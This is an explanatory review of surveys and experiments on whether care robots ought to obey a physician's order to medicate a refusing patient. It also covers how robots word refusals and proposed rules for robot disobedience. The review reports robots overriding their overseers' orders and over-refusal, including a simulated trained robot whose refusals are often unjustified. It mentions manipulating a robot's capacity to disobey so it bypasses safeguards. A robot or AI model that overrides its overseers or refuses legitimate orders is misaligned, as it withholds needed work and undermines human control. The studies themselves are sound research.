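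The poll described two patients. Emma is 68, an alcoholic and too frail to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, and she tells a care robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42, severely obese and partly paralysed after a stroke. His doctor has recommended a healthy diet, and he tells a care robot to bring him junk food. Respondents said how often the robot should comply (never, sometimes, often or always), first if the patient owned it and then if someone else did.

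When the patient owned the robot, more than three-quarters of respondents said that it should comply at least some of the time, despite the doctor's advice. Fewer than half said so when someone else owned it. Almost half of the people who had answered "always" for a robot that the patient owned switched to "never" when the owner was someone else.

When the poll asked directly whether a robot's obedience should depend on ownership, respondents split evenly. This result is compatible with the earlier answers, although Robohub sees a tension between them. The fall from three-quarters to just under half requires only about 30% of respondents to change their answers, and half of all respondents said that ownership should matter.

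The poll is weak evidence of how common these views are. Its respondents chose to take part, probably because robots interested them, and each saw both kinds of ownership, which draws attention to the difference. The comments are more useful because they contain a range of reasons. Some respondents thought owners may do as they like with their property, while others thought a care robot exists to improve the patient's health. Several suggested a compromise, such as a robot that declines once or twice and then gives in, or one that the patient and the doctor program together.

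Emma's case also differs from forced medication because she is requesting something, whereas the Helsinki patient is refusing it. Medical ethics and law protect refusals much more strongly than requests, because respecting a refusal only requires leaving the person alone, while fulfilling a request requires another person or a robot to act. Someone could consistently think that a robot should never hold Emma down and should never pour her a drink. If owning the robot affects opinions about requests, it may affect opinions about refusals much less, because a patient's claim over their own body does not depend on who paid for the robot. No experiment has used a scenario in which the patient owns the robot nurse.

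### Applying a rule or making a moral decision

People's doubts about machines in moral matters may depend on what they think the machine is doing. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish making a moral decision from moral compliance, which means upholding moral rules for decisions someone else has already made. In one of their examples, a clothing manufacturer has committed to avoiding forced labour. An AI that checks suppliers' records looks for breaches of a rule people have already agreed on, and doesn't decide whether forced labour is wrong.

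Across five studies, consumers rated AI more favourably than humans as enforcers of rules, although earlier research had found that they resist AI as a moral decision-maker. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that consumers prefer AI because they are less inclined to suspect a machine than a human of enforcing a rule to gain money or status or to avoid responsibility.

Honouring a patient's refusal can look like compliance with a rule. In ordinary medicine, it has long been settled that an adult with capacity may decline treatment, so a robot that stops when such a patient says no isn't judging whether the choice is wise. People who see its behaviour this way might accept it even if they would reject a robot that weighs autonomy against health for itself. They might also expect the robot to record the breach and report it to someone with authority, as a compliance officer would.

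The Helsinki story is harder to fit into this category. Its patient is in involuntary treatment, so the refusal alone does not determine what the robot should do. The robot has to weigh two courses of action, which resembles making a moral decision. Even in ordinary medicine, someone has to determine whether the patient has capacity, and a robot that did this would be using judgement before it had any rule to apply.

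The obedient robot is also following a rule, since its job is to carry out the chief physician's instructions. This is the plainest rule in the story, yet the obedient robot received the lowest approval. So people don't approve of a robot just because it follows rules. They presumably have to endorse the rule as well, as nearly everyone does with a ban on forced labour. In the story two rules conflict, so somebody has to decide which takes priority. If a hospital decides in advance and the robot only applies that decision, disobeying the physician is closer to compliance than if the robot chooses between the rules at the bedside.

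The idea about motives may explain why participants in Study 3B expected the disliked human to obey but not the disliked robot, which the competence experiments leave open. Forcing medicine on a struggling patient is unpleasant work, and a nurse who doesn't do it may have reasons other than respect for the patient. Participants knew that the disliked nurse came in late and avoided overtime, so they could easily have seen her disobedience as shirking. The disliked robot had a weak battery but no obvious interest in an easy shift. This explanation works less well for Study 3, where the nurse was error-prone but nothing suggested that she was lazy.

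Not everyone assumes that a machine is free of self-interest, however. A 91-year-old resident in the Helsinki interviews said she would accept forced medication if it was for her benefit, but would be on edge if she noticed that "the robot only thinks about itself". Other people might suspect the robot's owner instead, particularly if the owner was an insurance company that saved money whenever a patient went without an expensive drug. Researchers could compare a robot that leaves the patient unmedicated because a published hospital rule requires it with one that reaches the same decision by weighing the case. They could also tell half the readers of each version that the owner profits from the result.

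## Caring, trustworthy, responsible: three further judgements

The Helsinki approval score does not measure trust or responsibility, but the team explored them in interviews and in questions whose answers it left out of its main article. A team in Portugal put similar questions to readers of an adapted version of the story, and found that they approved of one nurse more than the other but trusted that nurse slightly less.

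### What care-home residents feared

For Study 1, Laakasuo and colleagues had an anthropologist interview 30 residents of nine residential homes in three large cities in southern Finland between October 2017 and June 2018. The residents, 12 men and 18 women, had an average age of 80. The anthropologist first asked what the word "robot" brought to mind, then read out the story in which the robot nurse forces the medicine on the patient, and later asked how the resident would feel if the nurse were human. Nobody heard the ending in which the robot disobeys, so the interviews are evidence of what people fear in an obedient robot, but not of whether they would welcome a disobedient one.

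The most common reactions were aversion, fear and unpleasantness, mainly because the patient had lost their autonomy. Many residents thought about this so intensely that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Those who still managed most of their daily activities felt most threatened. A few who needed a lot of care reacted less strongly and thought they "would get used to anything". This is hardly approval, since people who have already lost much of their independence may object less because they expect less.

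Residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better than a robot. Some found forced medication by a human more unnerving because she would be violating the patient's autonomy deliberately. Many others said that they could at least ask a human for her reasons or appeal to her empathy. Both views assume that a human nurse is aware of what she is doing.

They described the robot as cold, distant and impossible to negotiate with. The 83-year-old who objected that the medicine wasn't necessary also said it felt "very cold" for a robot to give it, though she didn't mind robots doing some tasks. An 85-year-old man said he trusted another person more, someone "who's a mammal like me". A 91-year-old woman wanted a nurse, a doctor or some other person behind the robot before she would follow its instructions.

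Laakasuo and colleagues connect these remarks to the philosopher Michael McKenna's account of moral responsibility as something like a conversation, in which people express their feelings and negotiate how to treat one another. Even when the order came from a doctor, a human nurse can take part in that conversation by finding out why the treatment is necessary and explaining it to the patient. Residents said the situation would be less frightening if a person explained what was happening.

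The interviews produced about 57,000 words of transcript, which the researchers analysed partly by counting words for emotions. The interviewer let residents set the pace, and two who were reminded of recent personal losses preferred to talk about care institutions and their own autonomy instead of robots. Everyone also heard about the robot first, so they gave their opinions of the human nurse after a story that had already upset many of them.

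### A refusal without a physician's order

The Portuguese team's experiment, published as *Ethics 4.0*, compares a human with a robot directly. Its story is also set in 2035 and its nurse is also called Lena, but she cares for a woman, Mrs M., at home. Mrs M., who has a physical illness and no cognitive problems, refuses a prescribed medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena tells her either that taking all of it will benefit her health or that not taking it will harm her health. The story ends with Lena either respecting the decision or saying that she doesn't accept it and that Mrs M. will have to take the medicine.

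No physician orders Lena to medicate a patient who refuses. She "follows medical instructions" programmed through an AI system, and somebody has prescribed the drug, but the story never presents respecting the refusal as defiance. The experiment therefore tests how people judge a nurse who respects a refusal, and provides little evidence about how they judge disobedience. It also doesn't test judgements of physical force, because the story ends after Lena speaks, before readers learn whether Mrs M. takes the medicine.

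These changes remove two difficulties of the Helsinki story. Readers know the patient can think clearly, and they don't have to imagine a struggle. But the human Lena also takes instructions from an AI system, which may make her seem more like the robot than an ordinary nurse would.

The team recruited participants through social networks and acquaintances in early 2021. They excluded 223 of the 841 participants for leaving more than half of the questions unanswered and another 94 for failing an attention check. The remaining 524 included 316 Brazilians and 179 Portuguese. Two-thirds were women, and the average age was 39. About 44% had looked after someone at home, but only 11.5% had needed such care themselves, so most judged the nurse as carers or bystanders.

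Eight versions combined two types of nurse, two decisions and two messages, and 60 to 72 people read each. They rated the nurse's behaviour on 16 statements about moral acceptance, adapted from a Helsinki scale longer than the ten-item one. They also rated her responsibility for the decision, her warmth (warm, kind, friendly), her competence (six words, including "capable", "efficient" and "confident") and her trustworthiness (reliable, sincere, honest). All ratings ran from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages, adjusted for characteristics such as education, with partial eta squared (η²) as the effect size.

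| Judgement | Respects refusal | Insists on medicine | η² | Human | Robot | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 | no significant difference | | 0.002 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 | 4.28 | 3.98 | 0.014 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 | no significant difference | | 0.002 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 | no significant difference | | under 0.001 |
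| Moral responsibility | no significant difference | | 0.001 | 4.44 | 3.30 | 0.116 |

Participants judged the nurse's behaviour more favourably and saw her as much warmer when she respected the refusal, but they rated her as slightly less competent and trustworthy. None of these differences depended significantly on whether she was a human or a robot.

The gap between human and robot in the Helsinki experiments does not appear here. The robot scored 5.07 for respecting the refusal and 4.54 for insisting on the medicine. From the overall averages, the human must have scored about 5.25 and 4.54, so people judged the two alike when they insisted. The uncertainty in that comparison is about a quarter of a point either way, too little to hide the gap of roughly 0.6 points in the larger Helsinki experiments. The scales and several details of the story differ, but the result is what one would expect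 if people object to robots using force on patients but not especially to robots insisting. It would also fit the idea that an order excuses a human more than a robot, because no physician gave an order in this story.

### Approval and warmth

The acceptance scale overlaps with the warmth scale, because two of its 16 statements describe Lena as "sympathetic" and "nice", which is close to calling her warm and kind. Warmth ratings were about 1.5 points higher when she respected the refusal. If ratings of these two statements rose by the same amount, they would account for roughly 0.19 points of the 0.62-point difference in acceptance, or a little under a third. Ratings of the other 14 statements would still be about half a point higher on average when she respected the refusal.

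The acceptance score may also have partly measured trust. The team left out one statement from the Helsinki scale and split another in two, so the original must also have had 16 statements. It may have been Lukin's scale, which included the statement that the nurse "is trustworthy". If *Ethics 4.0* kept that statement, its acceptance score measures trust to a small extent, and acceptance and trust diverged despite this overlap.

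*Ética 4.0* (Soares, 2021), the master's thesis behind the article, treats acceptability as a judgement of wrongness, responsibility as a judgement of blame, and warmth, competence and trustworthiness as judgements of character. This makes the divergence between the measures less surprising, because a decision can be right and still reveal a character that people wouldn't rely on in other situations.

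Whether Lena respected the refusal affected her perceived warmth about five times as much as whether she was human. On average, the human scored 0.30 points warmer than the robot, while a nurse who respected the refusal scored 1.49 points warmer than one who insisted. If the two effects simply add, the respectful robot would have scored about 4.7 and the insistent human about 3.5. The Finnish residents who called the robot cold had heard only about it forcing medicine on someone, so they may have been reacting partly to what it did.

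The researchers had also planned to include "well-intentioned" in the warmth measure, but dropped it because answers to it correlated too weakly with answers to the other items. Perhaps participants found the insistent nurse unfriendly but believed she meant well, as people often do with strict nurses.

The robot's ratings were also related to how participants imagined it looked. Participants who had read about the robot chose which of six pictures best matched the one they had imagined, and half chose one of the two most human-like. Those who chose more human-like pictures tended to rate the robot as more competent (a correlation of 0.23). The correlations with warmth, trustworthiness and moral acceptance were weaker, between 0.12 and 0.14. Because the pictures were not assigned at random, people who already thought well of the robot may have pictured it as more human-like.

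### Why an insistent nurse may seem more reliable

*Ethics 4.0* presents its results as a dilemma in which a nurse must accept decisions that may harm the patient to seem warm, and overrule them to seem competent and trustworthy. A plausible reason is that Lena has just said the medicine matters, so if she then gives way, a reader may conclude that she lacks conviction or that she would also give way when a refusal was dangerous. The article mentions a study of nursing homes in which nurses and physicians thought accepting a patient's wishes too readily could amount to negligence.

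However, insisting lowered the nurse's ratings much more than respecting the refusal did. When she respected the refusal, she was rated about 0.3 points lower on competence and on trustworthiness, but still well above the midpoint of 4 on both. Insisting lowered her warmth rating by 1.5 points, to below the midpoint. The true difference in trustworthiness could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.46 points. The team also tested seven effects on each of five judgements, and 35 tests produce one or two significant results on average even when there are no real effects. The results for warmth and acceptance are far too strong to be explained this way, but those for competence (p = 0.006) and trustworthiness (p = 0.011) are less secure.

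The wording of the scale may explain part of the competence result. "Efficient" and "confident" describe a nurse who gets patients to take their medicine and doesn't back down, whether or not her medical judgement is good. A scale about noticing side effects or knowing when to call a doctor might produce a different result.

The difference in trustworthiness also depended on what Lena had told the patient. After the message about benefits, the insistent nurse scored 5.54 and the respectful one 5.01. After the message about harm, their scores were nearly identical, at about 5.2. *Ethics 4.0* concludes that talking about health gains can help a nurse who doesn't accept the patient's decision. It would not obviously help a robot that intends to respect a refusal, because that robot did no better with the message about benefits, and perhaps slightly worse. The team had made no prediction about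 the messages, because earlier research on them was inconsistent, so this result needs repeating before anyone designs a robot's script around it.

Perceived competence did not differ between the robot and the human either, unlike in the euthanasia experiments described by the University of Turku. Deciding whether to end life support requires a prognosis, while both Lenas only have to repeat why a prescribed drug is worth taking. People may think a robot can do that and still doubt its ability to make decisions about a dying patient.

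*Ethics 4.0* suggests that warmth may matter more in long-term illness and competence in acute care. Soares cites rates of 30% to 60% for patients not taking medicines as prescribed, so a home-care robot would regularly encounter refusals and skipped doses and have to return to the same patient afterwards. The article also cites a study by Dai and MacDorman in which people were more inclined to follow a healthcare agent's recommendations if they saw it as warm and competent. A robot that insists on every tablet could become less persuasive over the following months, even if it seems more capable at first.

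"Trustworthy" may also mean different things to different people. Mrs M. might trust the robot that respects her decision, because she knows it won't overrule her. Her daughter, worried about missed doses, might trust the one that insists. The three words in the trustworthiness scale don't specify what Lena is trusted to do. Few participants had been in Mrs M.'s position.

The article distinguishes three relationships between carers and patients: paternalism, in which the carer makes most of the decisions; consumerism, in which the patient alone decides; and mutuality, in which they decide together. The two endings of Lena's story are close to the first two. The researchers recommend the third, in which Lena would accept the patient's refusal, try to understand the reasons for it, and work out with the patient what to do next. It is reasonable to hope that such a nurse would seem both warm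 and competent, but the experiment did not test this approach and there are no data on it yet.

### Trust in the Helsinki nurses

*Ethics 4.0* also contains the fullest summary of the trust and responsibility results from Helsinki. People rated the human nurse as more trustworthy than the robot, and forcibly medicating the patient made no difference to trust in either. They also held the human more responsible than the robot, whatever the nurse decided.

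The summary attributes these results to the 2023 article, which doesn't contain them. It presumably draws on the preprint that the Psychology of Technology Institute discussed in 2019. The summary gives no averages, so it shows that people trusted robots less than humans, but not how much they trusted either.

In most of the Helsinki experiments, people approved of nurses less when they forced the medicine on the patient, but did not trust them less. A reader can think that Lena was wrong to hold the patient down and still regard her as a dependable nurse who followed a doctor's instruction. When the robot disobeyed the doctor to respect the patient's refusal, people approved of it about as much as the human nurse who did the same, or more, but they still trusted it less.

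The Portuguese results differ on both points. Trustworthiness ratings there depended slightly on the decision and not at all on whether the nurse was human, and the estimate rules out an advantage for humans of much more than 0.2 points. The Helsinki questions may have concerned another kind of trust. People could easily call a machine that has no evident motive to lie "sincere" and "honest", and still refuse to be alone with it when it has orders to medicate them. Home care also involves less danger than a psychiatric ward where the nurse may use force.

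### Who answers for the harm

When the anthropologist asked the Finnish residents who was responsible for the forced medication, two-thirds named the supervising doctor or the person who had programmed the robot. About half would hold a human nurse responsible, though they still placed much of the responsibility on the doctor. Many weren't sure who should ultimately be held responsible, but they were adamant that it was not the robot.

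These answers concern a robot that obeyed, and they can't simply carry over to one that disobeys, because the doctor's position is different. Suppose a patient goes without the drug and has a seizure that it would have prevented. The doctor had ordered the drug, so residents who blamed the doctor for the forced medication would need to blame someone else, perhaps the hospital that let a robot overrule its physicians. Those who blamed the programmer could give the same answer as before. Laakasuo and colleagues report one combined number for the two groups, so we can't tell how many residents would have to change their answer.

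Responsibility produced the largest difference between human and robot in *Ethics 4.0*. The human Lena scored 4.44, above the midpoint, and the robot 3.30, below it, whether or not they respected the refusal. The researchers suggest that participants saw the human as having free will. They also describe the robot as "less harshly judged", which contradicts their finding that people found the two equally acceptable. Someone can be responsible for a good decision as well as a bad one, so the lower rating probably means that the robot got less credit for respecting the refusal, just as it got less blame for not respecting it.

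Participants rated only Lena's responsibility, not that of the prescriber, the company behind the AI system or whoever hired her. The robot's rating was 1.14 points lower than the human's, and participants may have assigned that responsibility to one of these others or to nobody. The second possibility is more troubling for a harmed patient who wants an explanation.

A University of Helsinki press release describes a related result from the story in which the patient dies of a sudden illness. People held the human nurse more responsible than the robot for the patient's fate, although her decision was unrelated to the death. Michael Laakasuo, who led the research, calls this perhaps the most worrying finding. But the summary in *Ethics 4.0* indicates that people generally hold human nurses more responsible than robots, so the death may not have increased the difference. Showing that it did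 would require comparing the difference when the patient dies with the difference when the patient lives, and the press release gives neither figure.

The disagreement over whether the drug is necessary makes responsibility harder to assign because, as Lukin points out, the story never makes clear who is mistaken, if anyone. It also doesn't specify whether forcing the medicine on the patient was legal or whether the nurse would face consequences for defying the doctor. Readers who think the doctor was wrong can trace any harm from obeying the order to the diagnosis, while those who think the robot's database was wrong can trace any harm from disobeying to whoever maintains it.

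The researchers did not ask whether the patient, Mrs M., was herself responsible for what happened to her health. When a capable adult refuses treatment and becomes worse, many people would say that the patient accepted the risk and that nobody else has to answer for it. *Ethics 4.0* includes a related measure of how involved participants were in their own health care, with statements such as "My health is my responsibility, not someone else's". Scores on that measure were almost unrelated to how responsible participants held Lena (a correlation of −0.05). However, the measure also includes statements about healthy habits and experience of the health system, and it concerns the participants' own health rather than Mrs M.'s.

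## How a robot refuses an order, and proposed rules for when it may

The robot in the Helsinki story either uses force or defies the physician. Laakasuo and colleagues do not say whether the disobedient robot tells anyone that the patient has gone without the drug. On a real ward, a physician who believes the patient took the medicine may misread the next day's symptoms, or raise the dose because the drug seems not to work. Human nurses have several options between force and silent defiance, and most proposals for disobedient robots depend on these options.

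### Between obeying and defying

| Act | What it may achieve | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient why | Brings out a side effect, a fear or a misunderstanding | The patient may feel cross-examined |
| Try again later | Gives distress time to pass | The drug may be urgent, and repeated requests become pressure |
| Tell the physician | Lets the person with authority reconsider | The physician may repeat the order |
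| Call a human nurse | Brings someone who can calm the patient and notice confusion | The nurse may use the force instead |
| Record the refusal | Shows the next shift what the patient missed, and why | Nobody may read the record in time |

Whether these acts count as disobedience depends on the order. If the physician wants the patient to have the drug by evening, a robot that waits an hour is still obeying. If the order is to give it at once, waiting an hour is disobedience, though mild and reversible. Asking the patient why they refuse can remove the conflict. For example, if the patient says that yesterday's tablet made them vomit, the physician may prescribe something else.

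Calling a human nurse is less neutral than it looks, because a person may still hold the patient down ten minutes later. The call would satisfy people who object only to robots using force, but it would do little for the patient unless the nurse persuades them to accept the drug or decides that it can wait.

Respondents to Vanderelst and Willems's 2020 survey generally preferred mild steps of this kind both to restraint and to doing nothing.

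### How people receive a robot's refusal

Researchers have tested the wording of robots' refusals mostly outside hospitals, and with orders quite unlike a physician's. For *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) recruited 60 volunteers from two United States naval research centres, and 55 passed enough attention checks. Participants read about two warehouse robots that moved pallets equally well until a remote worker told each to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One robot said "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other apologised, said that this would break safety regulations and left the pallet where it was.

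Participants rated both robots, and trusted the disobedient one more on every overall measure.

| Measure of trust | Obedient robot | Disobedient robot |
|---|---|---|
| "Trustworthy", one question (0 to 5) | 2.84 | 3.75 |
| Trust in its performance (0 to 5) | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Moral trust (0 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.86 | 4.38 |

Participants rated the disobedient robot as slightly less predictable, by 0.76 steps on an eleven-step scale. The answers varied enough that this difference could be due to chance, although Briggs and Wasylyshyn had found a similar one in an earlier study. Participants wanted a good way to monitor the robot's decisions about as much for one robot as for the other, so higher trust didn't make them want less supervision.

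The warehouse robot tells a remote worker about an exit the worker may not know about, and the worker would presumably withdraw the order on hearing of it. Lena's physician already knows that the patient is reluctant, so a robot that reports only the refusal tells the physician nothing new, but one that reports what its database contains about the drug might. The warehouse result therefore applies best to orders that rest on a mistake, such as a wrong dose, and least to orders that a physician gives fully aware of the patient's objection.

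*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) compared two ways a robot can refuse an order. Its 54 participants, mostly young people in Ukraine, read ten short stories in which someone gives a robot a plainly dangerous command. In one story, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate heavier than its rated capacity. The robot either lifts it, refuses empathically by saying it is worried that someone could get hurt, or refuses constructively by offering to fetch a dolly. Some of the stories take place in hospitals, but the study was not about patients who refuse treatment.

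On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' trust in the robot averaged 2.84 when it complied, 6.11 for the empathic refusal and 6.20 for the constructive one. They judged the constructive refusal safest and the empathic one most empathic. No robot in the study refused bluntly, so the effect of the kind wording can't be separated from the effect of refusing. The researchers only simulated robots that asked for clarification or proposed an alternative without refusing, and participants never rated those responses.

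A nursing robot could follow the constructive pattern by saying that it won't hold the patient down but can offer the drug again after supper, or ask the pharmacy for a liquid form. That would give the physician something to agree to, but it would not help if the physician had already rejected every alternative.

Tone mattered more in *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2025), another study set outside a clinic. Its 200 online participants watched videos of a team building electrical circuits. When one team member leaves the room, the other asks the robot to do something improper: tamper with pay codes, help with cheating, join in bullying or play a prank. The robot refuses in one of four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

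| Style of reply | Appropriate | Likely to be effective |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Formal and apologetic, citing rules | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Familiar, as if among friends | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Vague hints | 5.14 | 4.05 |

Participants preferred the two direct styles whatever the misdeed, and they judged the blunt reply closest to the harshness the request deserved. Mott and colleagues recommend what they call bounded proportionality, in which a robot always speaks directly but adjusts its harshness to the seriousness of the request.

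A physician who orders treatment under a legal power is not cheating or bullying anyone, so a rebuke would be out of place. The formal, apologetic style seems the best fit for a ward, though nobody has tested it on physicians. The robot should probably still be direct, though not harsh, because a busy doctor who hears a vague hint may think it has given the drug.

In written comments, about 20 participants asked what data the robot collected or worried about who would receive it, and some asked whether it would tell a supervisor. Patients might have the same worry about any robot that reports what happens around it. If it records every reason for refusing medicine, a patient who fears a longer hospital stay may stop giving honest reasons.

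Which reason the robot gives matters too. In Hanson, Briggs and colleagues' *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), a person tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup at somebody, sometimes a cup of hot coffee. The act is both wrong and difficult for the robot, and participants chose which reason it should give. The results suggest that a robot should consistently give the moral reason, and add its physical limits only in some situations. A nursing robot that said only that its arms were too weak to hold the patient would imply that a stronger robot should do it. This was not a clinical experiment either, and forced medication is more disputed than throwing coffee at someone, because many people defend it in some cases.

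### A robot that reminds and then alerts

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson developed one of the first worked-out rules for a robot facing a patient's refusal. *Robot Be Good*, their 2010 article in *Scientific American*, describes it for general readers. Their robot reminds a patient to take a medicine and, if the patient refuses, decides whether to alert a human overseer such as a doctor. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult.

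1. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit of the drug and how soon the patient would lose it.
2. The robot reminds the patient when the dose is due.
3. If the patient refuses, the robot tracks three duties as the hours pass: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Each has a value between −2 (seriously violated) and +2 (fully satisfied).
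4. The robot compares alerting the overseer with staying silent. Staying silent respects the patient's decision, but the harm and the lost benefit grow.
5. When the comparison favours alerting, the robot contacts the overseer.

The Andersons had a learning program derive a rule for weighing the duties, using cases in which ethicists agreed on the right answer. Roughly, the robot should challenge the patient's decision when accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously set back the patient's welfare. A small loss of benefit doesn't justify a challenge, because respect for autonomy outweighs it.

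An invented case shows how the timing works. Suppose a patient refuses a tablet at noon. Missing it could cause harm of size 2 after eight hours and lose a benefit of size 1 after four. If both grow steadily, then after *t* hours:

harm = 2 × *t* / 8, and lost benefit = *t* / 4, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the robot alerts the overseer when harm reaches 1 or lost benefit reaches 2. At two o'clock both are at 0.5, so the robot respects the refusal and may remind the patient again. At four o'clock harm reaches 1, and the robot calls the doctor. If the full harm took only two hours to develop, it would call at one o'clock. If missing the tablet caused no harm, the lost benefit would stop at 1 and the robot would never call.

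This suits a patient at home who puts off a tablet, but Lena's case raises two problems. The robot's calculation depends on accurate figures for harm, and the physician and the database disagree about how necessary the drug is. With the physician's figures the robot would raise the alarm early, and with the database's figures late or never. The overseer may also be the physician who gave the order, and may answer the alert by repeating the order. The Andersons' robot has no further step for that. But it can only remind and alert, so any force would have to come from a person.

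### Intelligent disobedience in five steps

Trainers teach guide dogs to ignore a command to cross the road when a car is coming. Researchers call this intelligent disobedience, and Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone have turned it into a procedure for robots. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) sets out the procedure's five steps, which apply to Lena-X.

1. **Global objectives.** The robot has standing goals that no single order changes, for instance keeping patients safe and respecting their refusals.
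2. **Local objectives.** It works out what the physician wants now, which is for the patient to take the medicine.
3. **Plan recognition.** It infers how the physician expects this to happen. The order may mean "use force if you have to", or the physician may have pictured a few minutes of persuasion.
4. **Consistency check.** It compares that plan with its goals. Force conflicts with respecting refusals. Whether leaving the patient unmedicated conflicts with safety depends on how necessary the drug is.
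5. **Mediation.** If there is a conflict, it proposes another plan, asks the physician to clarify the order or, if necessary, overrides it.

The robot in the Helsinki story skips most of the third and fifth steps. It never asks whether the physician meant it to use force, and it never proposes an alternative, so both endings would count as hasty under this scheme.

The outcome depends on what the designers put in the first step. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) shows this by working through the steps for an imagined resident, Mohammed. He has respiratory problems and depression, misses smoking, and asks a robot to fetch a bag from another room to help him relax. The robot infers that the bag contains cigarettes. It refuses because smoking would harm his health and breaks the home's rules, then offers chewing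 gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

So the same procedure that could lead Lena-X to protect a patient's choice leads this robot to overrule one. Mohammed is requesting something and Lena's patient is declining it, but the steps don't distinguish between the two cases. Paster and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the scheme imposes no particular ethics and that Mohammed might prefer to smoke if the choice were entirely his. They also note that he might only want a phone from the bag.

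They also admit that the scheme gives no explicit guidance when several users have conflicting goals. This weakness is decisive for forced medication. A guide dog has one handler, but Lena-X could treat the patient's refusal as an obstacle to the plan if the physician is its handler, or the physician's order as the threat if the patient is. The designers have to decide whose goals come first, and under what legal conditions, before the robot can begin the first step.

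Mirsky considers navigation well suited to robot disobedience because its goals are clear, its rules are well defined and sensors give immediate feedback. Surgery and mental health care lack these advantages, which she thinks encourages designers to err on the side of compliance. The case of an involuntary patient on a psychiatric ward is close to the hardest she describes.

### Which refusals a human may override

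*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) classifies robots' reasons for not complying with an order and proposes which ones the person giving the order may overrule.

| Reason for not complying | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
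| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To overrule the robot, users must show that they have the authority and accept liability for what follows. When the robot's objection is ethical or legal, they must also answer it in a structured dialogue. The reasoning is that people can consent to a danger to themselves, but a bystander has had no say. Slavkovik and colleagues don't apply this consistently, because elsewhere they hold that nobody should be able to overrule a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic, even though the danger is to the user.

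Forced medication could fall into either of two categories, and the category determines whether the physician may overrule the robot's refusal. The physician is the user, and the patient is another person who has not consented. If holding the patient down counts as endangering someone else, the physician may not overrule the robot. If it counts as unethical but not dangerous, the physician may do so after giving reasons and accepting liability. Both classifications are reasonable, because a struggle can injure someone but the main objection is moral. The robot's refusal could also be a safety problem if leaving the patient untreated is dangerous.

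The order of the checks also affects which reasons a robot can give for refusing. Slavkovik and colleagues summarise an older scheme by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz in which a robot asks, in turn, whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to, can do it now, has a duty to because of its role, and would break any norm by doing it. A robot too weak to restrain a patient would fail the second test. If it stopped there, it could cite only its weakness, and Hanson and colleagues' results suggest it should not do this. To give a moral reason, it would still have to check whether restraining the patient would break a norm.

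### Mistaken disobedience

A robot allowed to disobey for good reasons can also disobey by mistake. It might take a groan for a refusal, rely on an outdated database entry or confuse two patients. If most orders are sound, even an accurate robot could be wrong in many of its refusals. In a hypothetical example, a robot receives 1,000 orders and should refuse 40 of them. It correctly refuses 36 of those, but it also wrongly refuses 5% of the other 960, which is 48. More than half of its 84 refusals are then mistaken.

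Making a robot more cautious can also make it refuse more orders without justification. Kuzmenko and Shvai simulated a robot that refused any command whose estimated risk passed a fixed threshold. Harm still followed 26% of risky commands, and 91% of the refusals were justified. When a trained program controlled the refusals instead, harm followed only 0.5% of risky commands, but the robot refused almost twice as often and only 78% of its refusals were justified. It made about four unjustified refusals in each run of the simulation, compared with one under the fixed threshold.

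Experiments on trust have mostly presented robots that were right to disobey. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that mistaken refusals could make people trust a robot less than one that always complies, and in 2025 they were still collecting data to test this. Mirsky points out that a person might also manipulate a system's capacity to disobey so that it overrides its own safeguards. On a ward, a relative who wanted a patient off medication might learn which phrases make the robot stop giving it.

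One reply to the safety objection is to permit a robot only to decline to use force and immediately inform a human, who can reverse its decision. This narrow permission excludes acting against an order, such as by swapping the drug, unlocking a door or standing in a nurse's way, because such an act may do something that nobody can undo. In the example above, each of the 48 mistaken refusals would become a delay lasting until somebody arrived.

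Delay can still be deadly, since a patient having a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes. The reply therefore works only where a suitable person will see the robot's alert and can come in time. Staff who receive many needless alerts may also start to ignore them.

The hospital could narrow the permission further by forbidding robots to medicate anyone by force, whatever the order. Slavkovik and colleagues describe this kind of design, in which a machine always refuses commands from a fixed list, as simple but not very robust. For forced medication, the simplicity is a considerable advantage, because the robot would only have to recognise that the patient was refusing and that going on would take force. It would not have to assess the patient's capacity, the drug's necessity or the physician's legal powers. Patients who lawfully need treatment against their will would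 depend on human staff being there to give it.

### Rules and public approval

Of the three proposals, the Andersons' procedure fits public opinion best. It never uses force, which people consistently disliked in robots, and it calls someone when the danger grows, as respondents to the 2020 survey wanted. Its weak point is the alert, given the worries about reporting in Mott and colleagues' study.

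The five-step scheme can match or contradict those judgements, depending on which goal the robot puts first. If it puts respect for refusals first, it behaves like the disobedient robot that Helsinki participants preferred. If health always comes first, it treats a reluctant patient the way the care-home robot treats Mohammed. The Portuguese experiment suggests that people would approve of that less, even if the robot used no force.

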